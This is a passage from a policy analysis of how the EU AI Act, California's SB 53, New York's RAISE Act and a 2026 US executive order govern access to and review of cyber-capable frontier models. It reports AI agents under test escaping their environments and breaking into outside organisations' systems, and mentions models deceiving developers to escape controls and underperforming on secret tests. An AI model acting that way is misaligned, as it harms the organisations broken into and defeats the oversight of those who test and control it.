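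In May the Commission still had no access to Mythos, according to Schaefer's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (2026). Regnier said the Commission would ensure it had access, if needed, once its powers began, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. But those powers apply to general-purpose models as the Act defines them, and a developer could argue that a model it had never supplied in the EU was not one. The Commission can rebut that argument more easily now than in April, because the restricted programmes have grown and Anthropic has sold a version of the same model to the public.

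The think tank CEPS (2026) argued in June that Europe did not need a new law for models like Mythos because existing law mostly covered them. That is about right for models with European customers. Europe may be limited more by staff than by law. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, reported on the small part of the office that works on AI safety. Those 40 people have to follow every frontier developer in the world, and AISI needed five months to build a single cyber range.

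### The inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing left their test environments and broke into the systems of four outside organisations, including Hugging Face.

The Commission used its new powers for the first time in the last week of August. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, it asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or an AI from stealing a model, how much access they give to outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, did not name the companies. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine the company for not responding.

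On 14 October Virkkunen confirmed in a speech that the AI Office had sent such requests. The same day, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reported that both companies had already volunteered documents, which the AI Office had found insufficient. One of the office's questions was whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

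*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission could open formal investigations that month or in January. Bloomberg's sources said the Commission had asked for more detail on the breaches and on whether they had hit EU-based organisations. A spokesperson would say only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not found that OpenAI or Anthropic broke the law.

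The companies' best defence is probably that the Act does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its release. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) quotes the definition of a general-purpose model, which also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. So an unreleased model being tested seems to be outside the Act on both grounds. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" does not apply to development and testing. He thought it a stretch to say that a company had put an agent into service because the agent escaped.

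A Commission official agreed that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, according to the Euronews report quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The official argued that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has customers there. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

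The comparison is a good argument for having a law, but it doesn't fit the Act very well. The Act's duties begin when a provider supplies a model in the course of a commercial activity, and an agent that breaks into a company's servers affects the market without anyone supplying a model. The Act does say that testing "in real world conditions" falls outside the exclusion, and the agents did reach real systems. But neither developer had planned a test on Hugging Face or the other victims, so it is hard to classify these accidental break-ins as testing.

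Article 55 gives the Commission a better argument. It requires a provider whose model is on the market to assess risks that stem from the model's development, and the word "development" would have little effect if the Commission could never examine what happened before release. If a model escaped during testing and its developer later sold it in Europe, the Commission could ask whether the developer had properly assessed the risk of another escape, without having to treat the first escape as an offence. Bloomberg's sources made a similar argument, saying that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

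If that is the Commission's case, a lot depends on which models escaped and when their developers put them on the European market. Scannell is probably right about a model that its developer never released. OpenAI can also point out that it disclosed its breach in July, before the Commission could fine anyone under these rules.

Virkkunen has said the EU's existing rules are adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). That is hard to agree with while her officials need an analogy with viruses to explain how the rules apply.

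### California's SB 53

California's legislature dealt with the problem directly in SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026. The law covers developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

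The statute defines "deploying" a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. One third party is enough, and the definition has no location requirement. So giving a model to Glasswing's American partners was deployment, and giving it to a single bank in Frankfurt would be too. The statute makes an exception if the third party receives the model mainly to develop or evaluate it, which covers a testing laboratory but not a company that uses the model to secure its own products.

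By the time it deploys a model, the developer must publish a report on the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators took part. It may remove details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer does not need the state's approval, so it can deploy a dangerous model as long as it reports honestly and follows its own published safety framework.

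SB 53 also covers models that nobody outside the company can use. A large developer's framework must address catastrophic risk "resulting from the internal use" of its models, as quoted by Apollo. The developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of that risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets and gives the office in writing. The public does not see these summaries.

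AISI estimates that time horizons for cyber tasks double in under five months, so a developer could build and start using a much stronger model in the three months between summaries.

The larger weakness for restricted cyber models is the definition of catastrophic risk, which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. For cyberattacks, the model must also have acted with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision. A criminal who obtained Mythos and directed an attack step by step would be committing the misuse Anthropic restricted the model to prevent, but the attack would not meet this last condition, even if it caused $10 billion in damage.

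The rules on incidents have a similar gap. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control over a model, or theft of its weights, counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. An agent that leaves its test environment and copies a company's data causes neither. The developer might still have to report it if the model deceived the developer to escape its controls, did so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and did so in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The summer's break-ins could easily fail to meet one of these conditions.

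The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader. It includes serious harm to property and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, but it is also unclear whether stolen data would qualify.

Under SB 53, only California's attorney general can seek penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for a company that charges for access to a frontier model, and the publicity would probably hurt it more.

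### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought it close to California's law. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendments removed that ban.

New York's law gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident after they determine that one has occurred, and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them. The deadline is shorter than California's, which is an improvement for cyber incidents because other companies may be running the same vulnerable software. But the act was not yet in force in early December 2026, so no developer had to send New York a report about anything that happened that summer.

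| Law | Developers with the main duties | Deadline for reporting an incident | Maximum penalty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules | Those placing a model on the Union market, usually one trained with over 10²⁵ operations | Without undue delay | 3 per cent of annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
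| California, SB 53 | Those with a model trained with over 10²⁶ operations and revenue over $500 million | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | As in California, after the amendments | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |

In a December 2025 executive order, the US president directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. But a president can't repeal a state law by executive order, and Congress had not passed proposals to override such laws by early December.

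### Should the law cover models that nobody outside can use?

A law that applies only after a model's release takes effect too late, because developers have their strongest models for weeks or months before anyone else does and often run them with the safeguards off. In early August, OpenAI's unreleased Astra would have been a more attractive target for theft than any model on sale. The summer's break-ins also involved models that were still being tested.

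If duties begin with the first customer, a developer also has an incentive to avoid them by keeping its best model for itself and selling only what the model produces. Apollo worries most about companies using unreleased models to automate AI research, because each model would help build a stronger one before any regulator had seen the first.

The independent experts who advise the Commission met on 9 October to discuss models escaping control, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*. Bot Mutiny, citing Euronews, reports that they warned of inadequate security and safety practices at leading laboratories, and that there was concern that many incidents go unreported. That concern matters because outsiders know about the summer's incidents largely from what the companies chose to disclose.

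However, a model in training changes constantly, and a developer may have dozens of experimental versions at once. A duty to evaluate and document each one would require a lot of work on models that the developer will soon delete. It might also discourage the tests that governments most want. A rule that punished every escape would also have punished AISI for the incident in its own tests. And a regulator that held the weights or detailed descriptions of unreleased models would be an attractive target for spies.

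Some lawyers would add that ordinary law already covers the harm. The AI Act's research exclusion requires developers to follow other EU law, and hacking is a crime in most places, regardless of whose software does it. In California, a legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI under the state's computer crime law over the Hugging Face breach, a suit OpenAI calls completely without merit. But computer crime laws usually depend on intent, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the breach. Victims can also sue only after the damage is done, and only if they find out who did it.

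The objections to licensing or fully evaluating every internal model are strong, but they are much weaker against a duty to secure the most capable models, tell a regulator in confidence that they exist, and report quickly when one gains unauthorised access to an outside system. SB 53 already contains much of this. A legislature that copied it would do well to make such access reportable even if no one is injured, and to drop the requirement that a catastrophic cyberattack happen without a human in charge.

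## Arranging government review before a model is shared

Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's SB 53 requires a developer to show a model to a government before the first customer gets it. No US federal law required this in the spring of 2026 either, so the federal government could examine a model like Mythos in advance only if its developer agreed. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which sets up a procedure for such agreements. An executive order instructs federal agencies and cannot create new duties for private companies unless a statute supports it. Section 3 of the order, which covers frontier models, contains no such duties.

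### What section 3 provides

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to produce a classified test and a voluntary framework.

The test measures "advanced cyber capabilities", and officials use it to set the threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was bad at hacking would fall below that threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, decides whether a model is covered. The director consults White House cyber and science officials, the Pentagon and CISA, the agency that protects civilian government networks. NIST, whose office CAISI has tested models since 2024, is consulted on the design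 of the test, but the order does not list it among those consulted on individual models.

Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model under development is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the trusted partners who get it early. The order's text places the 30 days before release to "other trusted partners", though press reports often describe them as a period before public release. The order limits the length of the government's access but sets no length for the partners' early access, which is a strange omission because the partners are the ones who would use the time to repair software.

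The order makes the government's access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure, and leaves the details to the framework. These requirements mainly protect the developer from the government. Official testers often work with a version that has no safeguards, so a thief or a dishonest official could do more damage with it than with the version on sale.

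Section 3 has no procedure for failing or delaying a model, and clause (c) adds that nothing in the section authorises mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting" of new models. Section 3 therefore doesn't stop a developer from releasing a model after an alarming result from the NSA. Section 5 contains the usual disclaimer that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer that thinks the NSA has wrongly labelled its model has no remedy under the order.

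The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the scheme could miss risks if major developers decline to take part, officials define covered models narrowly, or the review is too short. A 30-day review seems long enough to run existing tests. AISI got a clear answer about GPT-6.2 Astra in four days, but it used a cyber range that had taken five months to build. Thirty days may well be too short if a model has a dangerous ability that nobody has prepared a test for.

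### The draft that Trump did not sign

Trump had been due to sign a version of the order on 21 May. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the invited executives were already flying to Washington, according to Frazier and Rozenshtein's *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026).

The draft, which Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces in full, is nearly identical to the signed order and contains the clause against mandatory licensing word for word. The lobbying firm BGR, in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), identifies two notable differences. The draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a model instead of 30, and it called for consulting the director of NIST directly rather than through the Secretary of Commerce.

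The opponents were David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser until March, Elon Musk of xAI, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Sacks reportedly told the president that companies were already cooperating, that a review could slow them down and help China, and that a voluntary system might become mandatory. Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* reported that the opponents found allies at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office.

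OpenAI and Anthropic, however, had both indicated that they favoured voluntary vetting, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly wanted the order signed. Steve Bannon, a longtime Trump ally, and more than 60 other conservatives wanted to make testing compulsory. Some in industry had pushed for a 14-day window.

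Cutting the window to 30 days was a meaningful concession on speed. At the pace AISI estimated in February, a 90-day hold would let competitors gain about three-fifths of a doubling in time horizon on the held model. Frazier and Rozenshtein also cite a recent three-month period in which developers released six models, and question whether CAISI could review that many at once.

The shorter window does not ease the fear that a voluntary review will turn into a licence, because a company would then need permission whether the wait was 30 days or 90. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, concluded that Sacks had won the battle over timing but "lost the war", because Trump signed nearly the same order twelve days later.

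### The August framework

The framework was due on 1 August. On 3 August a White House official said that the administration had finished it on time, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. Officials went through it with invited companies on 4 August. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and smaller companies among the attendees. Google also attended. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that the administration would not publish the framework.

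The order classifies the benchmarking process, and with it the threshold, but not the framework. The White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

Reports conflict on how much the leading companies knew in advance. Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, while Semafor was told that AI firms including those three had not seen details before the briefing. Both could be accurate if the companies commented on an early or partial version.

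The public has learned about the contents from leaks, mostly those reported in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August. The table compares the leaked contents with the two versions of the order.

| | May draft | Signed order | August framework, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models | Those above a classified threshold of cyber ability | The same | Closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, neither clearly defined |
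| Who decides or reviews | The NSA director decides which models are covered | The same | Officials from several agencies carry out the review |
| Government access | Up to 90 days before trusted partners | Up to 30 days before trusted partners | Up to 30 days, preferably with a version close to release |
| Security | "Appropriate" requirements | The same | High-security storage and detailed access logs |
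| Open models | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Excluded, with a statement that nothing restricts them after release |

Asking for a version close to release is sensible, because an early version can be less capable than the one customers will get, as the first Mythos Preview was. But a later review leaves the developer less time to fix any problems the reviewers find.

Axios reported a leaked detail that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review, but outsiders cannot be sure whose employees this means. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, takes this to mean that a developer's staff would have restricted use of their own model. If so, the framework covers internal use, which most AI laws barely address, and places much greater demands on developers than the order does. But the order's insider-risk protections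 apply to the government's access, so the detail may refer to federal employees.

Smaller developers objected mainly to being left out. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported a worry that firms without a briefing would not volunteer because they did not know what they would be volunteering for. Companies that publish their models' weights were unsure whether they could submit a model at all. According to Nolan, some feared that customers would switch to closed models that looked "government-approved". The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The White House gave Big Tech an AI cheat sheet* complained that the largest companies can now build to a standard their competitors have never seen.

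This complaint is strongest for a company whose next model might come close to the threshold. A company with a much weaker model probably loses little, since the review and its month's delay would not apply to it.

Officials told companies in August that they would hold a public event about the framework later that month. The White House had not released the framework's text by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The public can't know whether any of the autumn's releases, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, went through the new procedure unless a developer or an official discloses it.

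### Chinese models

The strongest Chinese models, such as Moonshot's Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen, are open, which puts them outside the framework. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for them. He is surely right, because the procedure depends on a company wanting to stay on good terms with Washington, and a pre-release review cannot recall a model that anyone could already download.

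Axios lists other measures the administration has considered. One would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Another was to put the Chinese developers on the Entity List, which would effectively bar American access without a licence. Officials also discussed an advisory discouraging the use of Chinese models. In August the administration was still far from settling on any of these.

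Critics thought the exemption itself would help Chinese companies. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution pointed to the "huge overlap" between the best open models and the best Chinese ones. The review delays American closed models but not their Chinese competitors, though a delay of a month at most is a modest handicap. The more serious problem is that the review's benefit doesn't last. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 within six months, so defenders have to quickly use whatever they gain from an early look at an American model.

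### GPT-5.6 Sol, day by day

The government acted before its framework was ready. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the White House Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy had asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners at first. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company in advance to restrict a launch. Its source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. A day earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had spoken to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to make sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

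OpenAI opened a limited preview of GPT-5.6 Sol and two smaller versions, Terra and Luna, on 26 June. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*, the company had told the government which partners were taking part. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that officials were approving access customer by customer, which would be close to a permit requirement rather than a courtesy notice.

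OpenAI complied but objected in the same post, saying it did not believe this kind of process "should become the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, including cyber defenders. Altman had told employees much the same and said he hoped to release the model a couple of weeks later.

The administration approved the release of GPT-5.6 on 7 July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 8 July. Politis' *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay*, relaying Axios, said the Commerce Department made the decision after further testing. OpenAI made all three versions generally available on 9 July, as Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported.

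The government cleared the model 11 days after the preview began, and the public got it after 13. The order's 30 days come before the partners get the model, whereas OpenAI's 13 days came after, so the two periods can't be directly compared.

The earlier stage is harder to measure. Axios's source said that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic suspended its models on 12 June. By that account, the work began at least 14 days before the preview and at least 27 days before general release. It is not known how many of those days the government's testers spent with the model.

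The 13-day delay did little harm, and it gave the partners a head start of the same length. The precedent is more troubling. The order has the NSA director decide whether a model is covered but doesn't make anyone responsible for approving its release. With GPT-5.6, two White House offices made the request and the Commerce Department reportedly gave the permission. The government had controlled the step from partner access to public release before the framework existed, and section 3 doesn't address that step.

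Early government access has not always involved a dispute. According to Forlini, Google disclosed on 21 July that officials had early access to 3.5 Flash Cyber, one of the company's models, ahead of its launch.

### Is the review voluntary?

When Trump signed the order, Senator Bernie Sanders complained that it was voluntary and did "almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, described a "continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'". Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, quotes both. By August, Thierer was calling the framework a "de facto licensing regime".

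Sanders is right on paper that a developer can decline, but clause (c) limits only what section 3 authorises. The government keeps all its other federal powers, and ten days after the signing it used export law to bar foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5. An unnamed source in Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models* said the government had tested Fable before its release and cleared Anthropic to launch it. If that is true, taking part in a voluntary review did not protect the company from losing its product three days after launch.

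The White House's request to OpenAI became public less than two weeks later, and by then OpenAI knew what the government could do. But OpenAI may have agreed for reasons other than fear. It had supported the draft order in May, Altman said that the signed order "gets the balance right", and the company was discussing GPT-5.6 with officials before Anthropic's trouble began.

*'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) predicts that government contracts will make review compulsory. Congress could require agencies to buy only reviewed models. It set a similar requirement for technology accessible to people with disabilities, and vendors found it cheaper to make all their products accessible than to keep a separate line for the government. The White House could also change purchasing rules without Congress. The Department of Energy has already made compliance with the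 administration's "unbiased AI" principles a condition of winning contracts and getting paid.

An individual agency could also give a bidder a better rating for having gone through the review. Tillipman argues that this informal preference is often the most powerful at first, because companies adjust before anyone has announced a requirement. A developer with no government contract could still face pressure, because a contractor that builds the developer's model into its product will pass on the agency's demands.

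She argues by analogy, and the best example is FedRAMP, the federal security check for cloud services, which began as guidance, became practically necessary for selling to the government and was eventually written into law. She was writing in June, before the framework existed, and cites no contract that made this review a condition. But the conditions for a similar shift exist. Section 2 of the order tells CISA to help agencies, local authorities and operators such as rural hospitals get covered frontier models where appropriate, and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic earlier in the year had shown every developer what it could lose in a dispute with the government.

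A start-up without federal customers can therefore decline the review about as freely as the text implies, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would find it very hard to refuse.

Even they still have one real choice, which is whether to mention a model at all. The America First Policy Institute calls this the "undisclosed-models loophole". A company can finish a stronger model and let its staff use it while the government knows little about what the model can do. The institute cites reports that a successor to Mythos finished training in late June and faced no export controls. It wants officials to make clear that the rules apply to any system at or above the level of the company's best, whatever its stage of development. That would close the loophole, but a duty to disclose models is hard to reconcile with a voluntary framework.

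### What secrecy protects

There are good reasons to keep the test secret. A developer that knew the tasks could avoid the label by training its model to do badly on them, and an attacker could learn methods from them. The test presumably also draws on the NSA's knowledge of what foreign hackers are doing, which is classified anyway. Even Tillipman, one of the order's sharper critics, accepts that the test set should stay confidential.

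The case for a secret threshold is weaker. Officials could publicly describe the ability that triggers coverage, as OpenAI does for its "Critical" rating, and keep only the tasks and scores secret, because developers might tune their models to land just under a published cutoff.

None of these reasons applies to the framework, which covers matters such as who sees a model, for how long and under what security. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Forlini could not determine whether the motive was national security or a wish to avoid outside comment.

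The loss of predictability affects some parties more than others. Frazier and Rozenshtein argued in May that without an order, the government would get access through back channels, on terms set case by case. That happened with GPT-5.6 even with an order in place. A finished framework should make the process more predictable for the companies that were briefed, as long as officials follow it. American allies, whose agencies might hope to be trusted partners, were not told whether foreign governments qualify.

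Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. The government that labels models also buys them, has a say in who gets them early, and has been in court with one of their developers. If the NSA director treated two rival models differently, the disadvantaged company might never find out. A losing bidder can challenge the visible terms of a federal contract, but Tillipman thinks it probably could not challenge the classified benchmark behind them. Representative Lori Trahan, who is co-sponsoring a bill on the subject, wants the work done in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned".

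In June, officials told CAISI, the civilian agency that was already reviewing models, to pause public reports on its reviews while the administration implemented the order, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The pause was either short or incomplete, because NIST published an assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July.

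Tillipman wants CAISI to publish a common method and accredit private testers, with the NSA supplying the threat details in a confidential annex. This is a better design than the order's, and it would avoid gathering every unreleased model in one place that spies could target. But it needs money and legal authority that CAISI does not have and only Congress can provide. Officials could publish the framework without either, blacking out any passages that would reveal something about the classified test.

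## Deciding which organisations get access and on what conditions

Executive Order 14409 lets officials help a developer choose its trusted partners. According to the text in the Federal Register, the purpose is secure innovation and better cybersecurity for critical infrastructure. The order contains no selection criteria, doesn't specify how many partners can be chosen, and doesn't cover what happens if the developer and the officials disagree.

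Anthropic had been choosing recipients for eight weeks when Trump signed the order. By the end of June, officials were approving customers themselves. A third method is to publish criteria and admit anyone who meets them. OpenAI's application scheme comes closest to this.

### The numbers, and the White House's objection

Anthropic counts roughly 50 initial partners. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* gives a figure of around 40, including at least two federal bodies. The figures probably differ because Anthropic's launch announcement named some partners and then mentioned more than 40 others.

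| Date in 2026 | Organisations with access, or proposed for it | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50, for Mythos Preview | Anthropic |
| Late April | About 70 more, which would have made 120 | Anthropic proposed it and the White House objected |
| 2 June | About 150 more, which made about 200 | Anthropic, after weeks of work with the US government |
| 26 June | A "small group" for Mythos 5; roughly 20 customers for GPT-5.6 Sol | The administration approved them |
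| From 6 October | Applicants who meet the terms of Anthropic's three access levels | Anthropic, with a government role at the highest level |

An anonymous administration official told Bloomberg on 29 April that the White House disagreed with Anthropic's plan to expand access to its Mythos model. *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*, by Lowenkron and Anderson, quotes no document for this objection. Unnamed sources told The Wall Street Journal that the White House objected because Anthropic might not have enough computing power to serve more users without slowing the government's own use. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* adds a worry about misuse and notes that the National Security Agency was already using the model.

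Limited computing capacity is a weak reason to refuse anyone access. A customer that needs guaranteed capacity can pay to reserve it, and the other 70 organisations can wait when the machines are busy. The capacity argument also put the White House in an awkward position, because one part of the government was competing for computer time with the companies that another part wanted to keep out. Misuse was a more serious worry, because Anthropic had just lost control of access to the model.

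### The unauthorised access in April

On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a handful of people in a private online chat group gained unauthorised access to it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, relays Bloomberg's report that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used the model continuously from that day, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when Bloomberg published its story about two weeks later. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment and had no evidence that the access extended beyond that environment or affected Anthropic's core systems.

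As far as anyone has reported, the group could use the model but did not copy its weights. This matters because a developer can shut off an account but can't recall copied weights.

David Lindner, security chief of the firm Contrast Security, told Fortune that a leak "was bound to happen". He said thousands of people across the partner companies probably had access, and every new member made a leak more likely. He is right that wider access adds risk, but this leak reportedly came through one of Anthropic's suppliers, not a Glasswing partner. Anthropic would have had the same supplier with only five partners, so the incident is a poor reason to keep 70 power companies, banks or software firms off the list. It does justify asking how Anthropic controlled its suppliers. Lindner also concluded that China must already have broken in, but his only evidence was that amateurs had done so.

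Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes three of the summer's break-ins to a misconfiguration in a third party's test environment. The models got out in the summer, whereas people got in during April, but both times the weak point was an outside supplier that would not appear on any list of approved recipients.

### What changed by June

The June expansion was twice the size of the one the White House had opposed five weeks earlier. Neither side appears to have publicly explained the change, but Anthropic described some differences when it announced the new group.

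Officials may have taken part in expanding access. Anthropic said the expansion followed several weeks of close collaboration with its partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government. It also said new organisations would have to meet its security requirements before getting the model. The new group included more organisations in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, sectors mostly missing from the first group. The executive order signed the same day was meant to protect these kinds of infrastructure.

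The announcement does not mention computing capacity. Anthropic may have found more, or capacity may never have been the main obstacle. The most likely explanation is that officials had a say in the June list but had none in April. If so, the White House was really objecting to being left out, and a developer could avoid a similar dispute by consulting early.

However, consultation gave Anthropic little protection against later restrictions. The June group included organisations based in more than 15 countries, and ten days later the government barred all foreign nationals from Mythos 5.

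### When officials approve the customers

On 26 June OpenAI said only customers approved by the Trump administration could use GPT-5.6 Sol. Hours later Anthropic said the government would let it restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that OpenAI had named none of the roughly 20 approved customers. Representative Lori Trahan complained that the administration was deciding access company by company, with "No law. No process. No oversight."

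*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (CNBC, 17 July 2026) cites two people familiar with the matter, one of whom said that future releases would need explicit government approval of each partner. CNBC also reported that Gold Eagle, the administration's new clearinghouse for software flaws, would have the White House approve which companies got new models. A White House official denied that the administration approves releases, and said that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies".

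The denial is very hard to reconcile with both companies' public statements in June that they were supplying government-approved customers. Quartz (2026) called the result a "state-curated access list", which is a fair description. The evidence that approval became a general rule is much weaker. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, reported that the Glasswing and Daybreak lists "now require government approval", but CNBC's source was talking about the future. The order describes the clearinghouse as a body for finding flaws and distributing patches, with no role in choosing who gets a model. When Anthropic published its access levels in October, it mentioned a review involving the US government only for the highest level.

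Companies that wanted to become trusted partners did not know how to qualify. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* suggested that membership might be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". A month later, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) pointed out that trusted partner status still had no public criteria, so nobody could properly assess whether an organisation was eligible.

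### Which method works best

A developer that chooses its own recipients can move quickly, and it knows what the model can do and how many users its computers can serve. But it also has business interests in the choice. Amazon, for example, was a Glasswing partner from the first day and is Anthropic's main cloud-computing backer. Amazon would belong on almost any sensible list, but outsiders cannot check whether a less familiar company deserved a place.

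In June, Anthropic chose partners mainly by how many people a successful attack on their code would affect, and it estimated more than 100 million for most of them. This favours suppliers of widely used software, which makes sense because one repair by the supplier can protect all its customers. But a small hospital or water company will never meet that test, although the executive order tells officials to help such operators get covered models where appropriate. Even though a small utility can't rewrite the control software it buys, it could use a model to find its own forgotten passwords and badly configured machines, which no supplier will fix.

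Officials know things that a developer doesn't, such as which companies foreign intelligence services are targeting and which obscure supplier's failure would cause a blackout. They are also answerable to Congress, at least in principle, but Congress could not easily question the choices made in June because the list was secret and the administration denied approving anything. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes the question of who may use these models moving out of open politics in a "quiet relocation."

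The Federation of American Scientists proposes published criteria for access, written by NIST in consultation with the NSA and CISA. The criteria would be "function-based", meaning that an applicant would qualify by what it does, such as running a power grid or maintaining widely used software. OpenAI took a similar approach in April. Axios reported that government bodies went through the same vetting as commercial applicants, and an OpenAI executive said the approach would give access to more organisations, such as local water utilities.

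Eligibility criteria also need a rule for priority, because far more applicants will qualify than any developer can serve or monitor at the start. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the strongest cyber tools. A criminal group can also read the criteria and set up a front company that meets them.

Published criteria are the best starting point. The developer can apply them, and the government can keep the power to object to an applicant on stated security grounds before a set deadline. The names of successful applicants can stay confidential, since attackers could use a public list to choose whose accounts to steal.

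### Conditions a government could require

Section 3 of the order does not authorise a mandatory licence, so under that section the government has to ask developers to put conditions in their contracts. When the government is the buyer, it can write the conditions itself.

An identity check shows that an organisation exists and that the applicant works there. It reveals little about how the applicant will use the model, so the contract must also limit the permitted uses. The clearest limit is to allow use only on systems that the partner owns or has written permission to test. The limit must apply however the partner gets access, because otherwise a partner could avoid it by buying the same model from a reseller. Anthropic says its policies for its most capable models apply wherever it offers them, including on other companies' cloud platforms.

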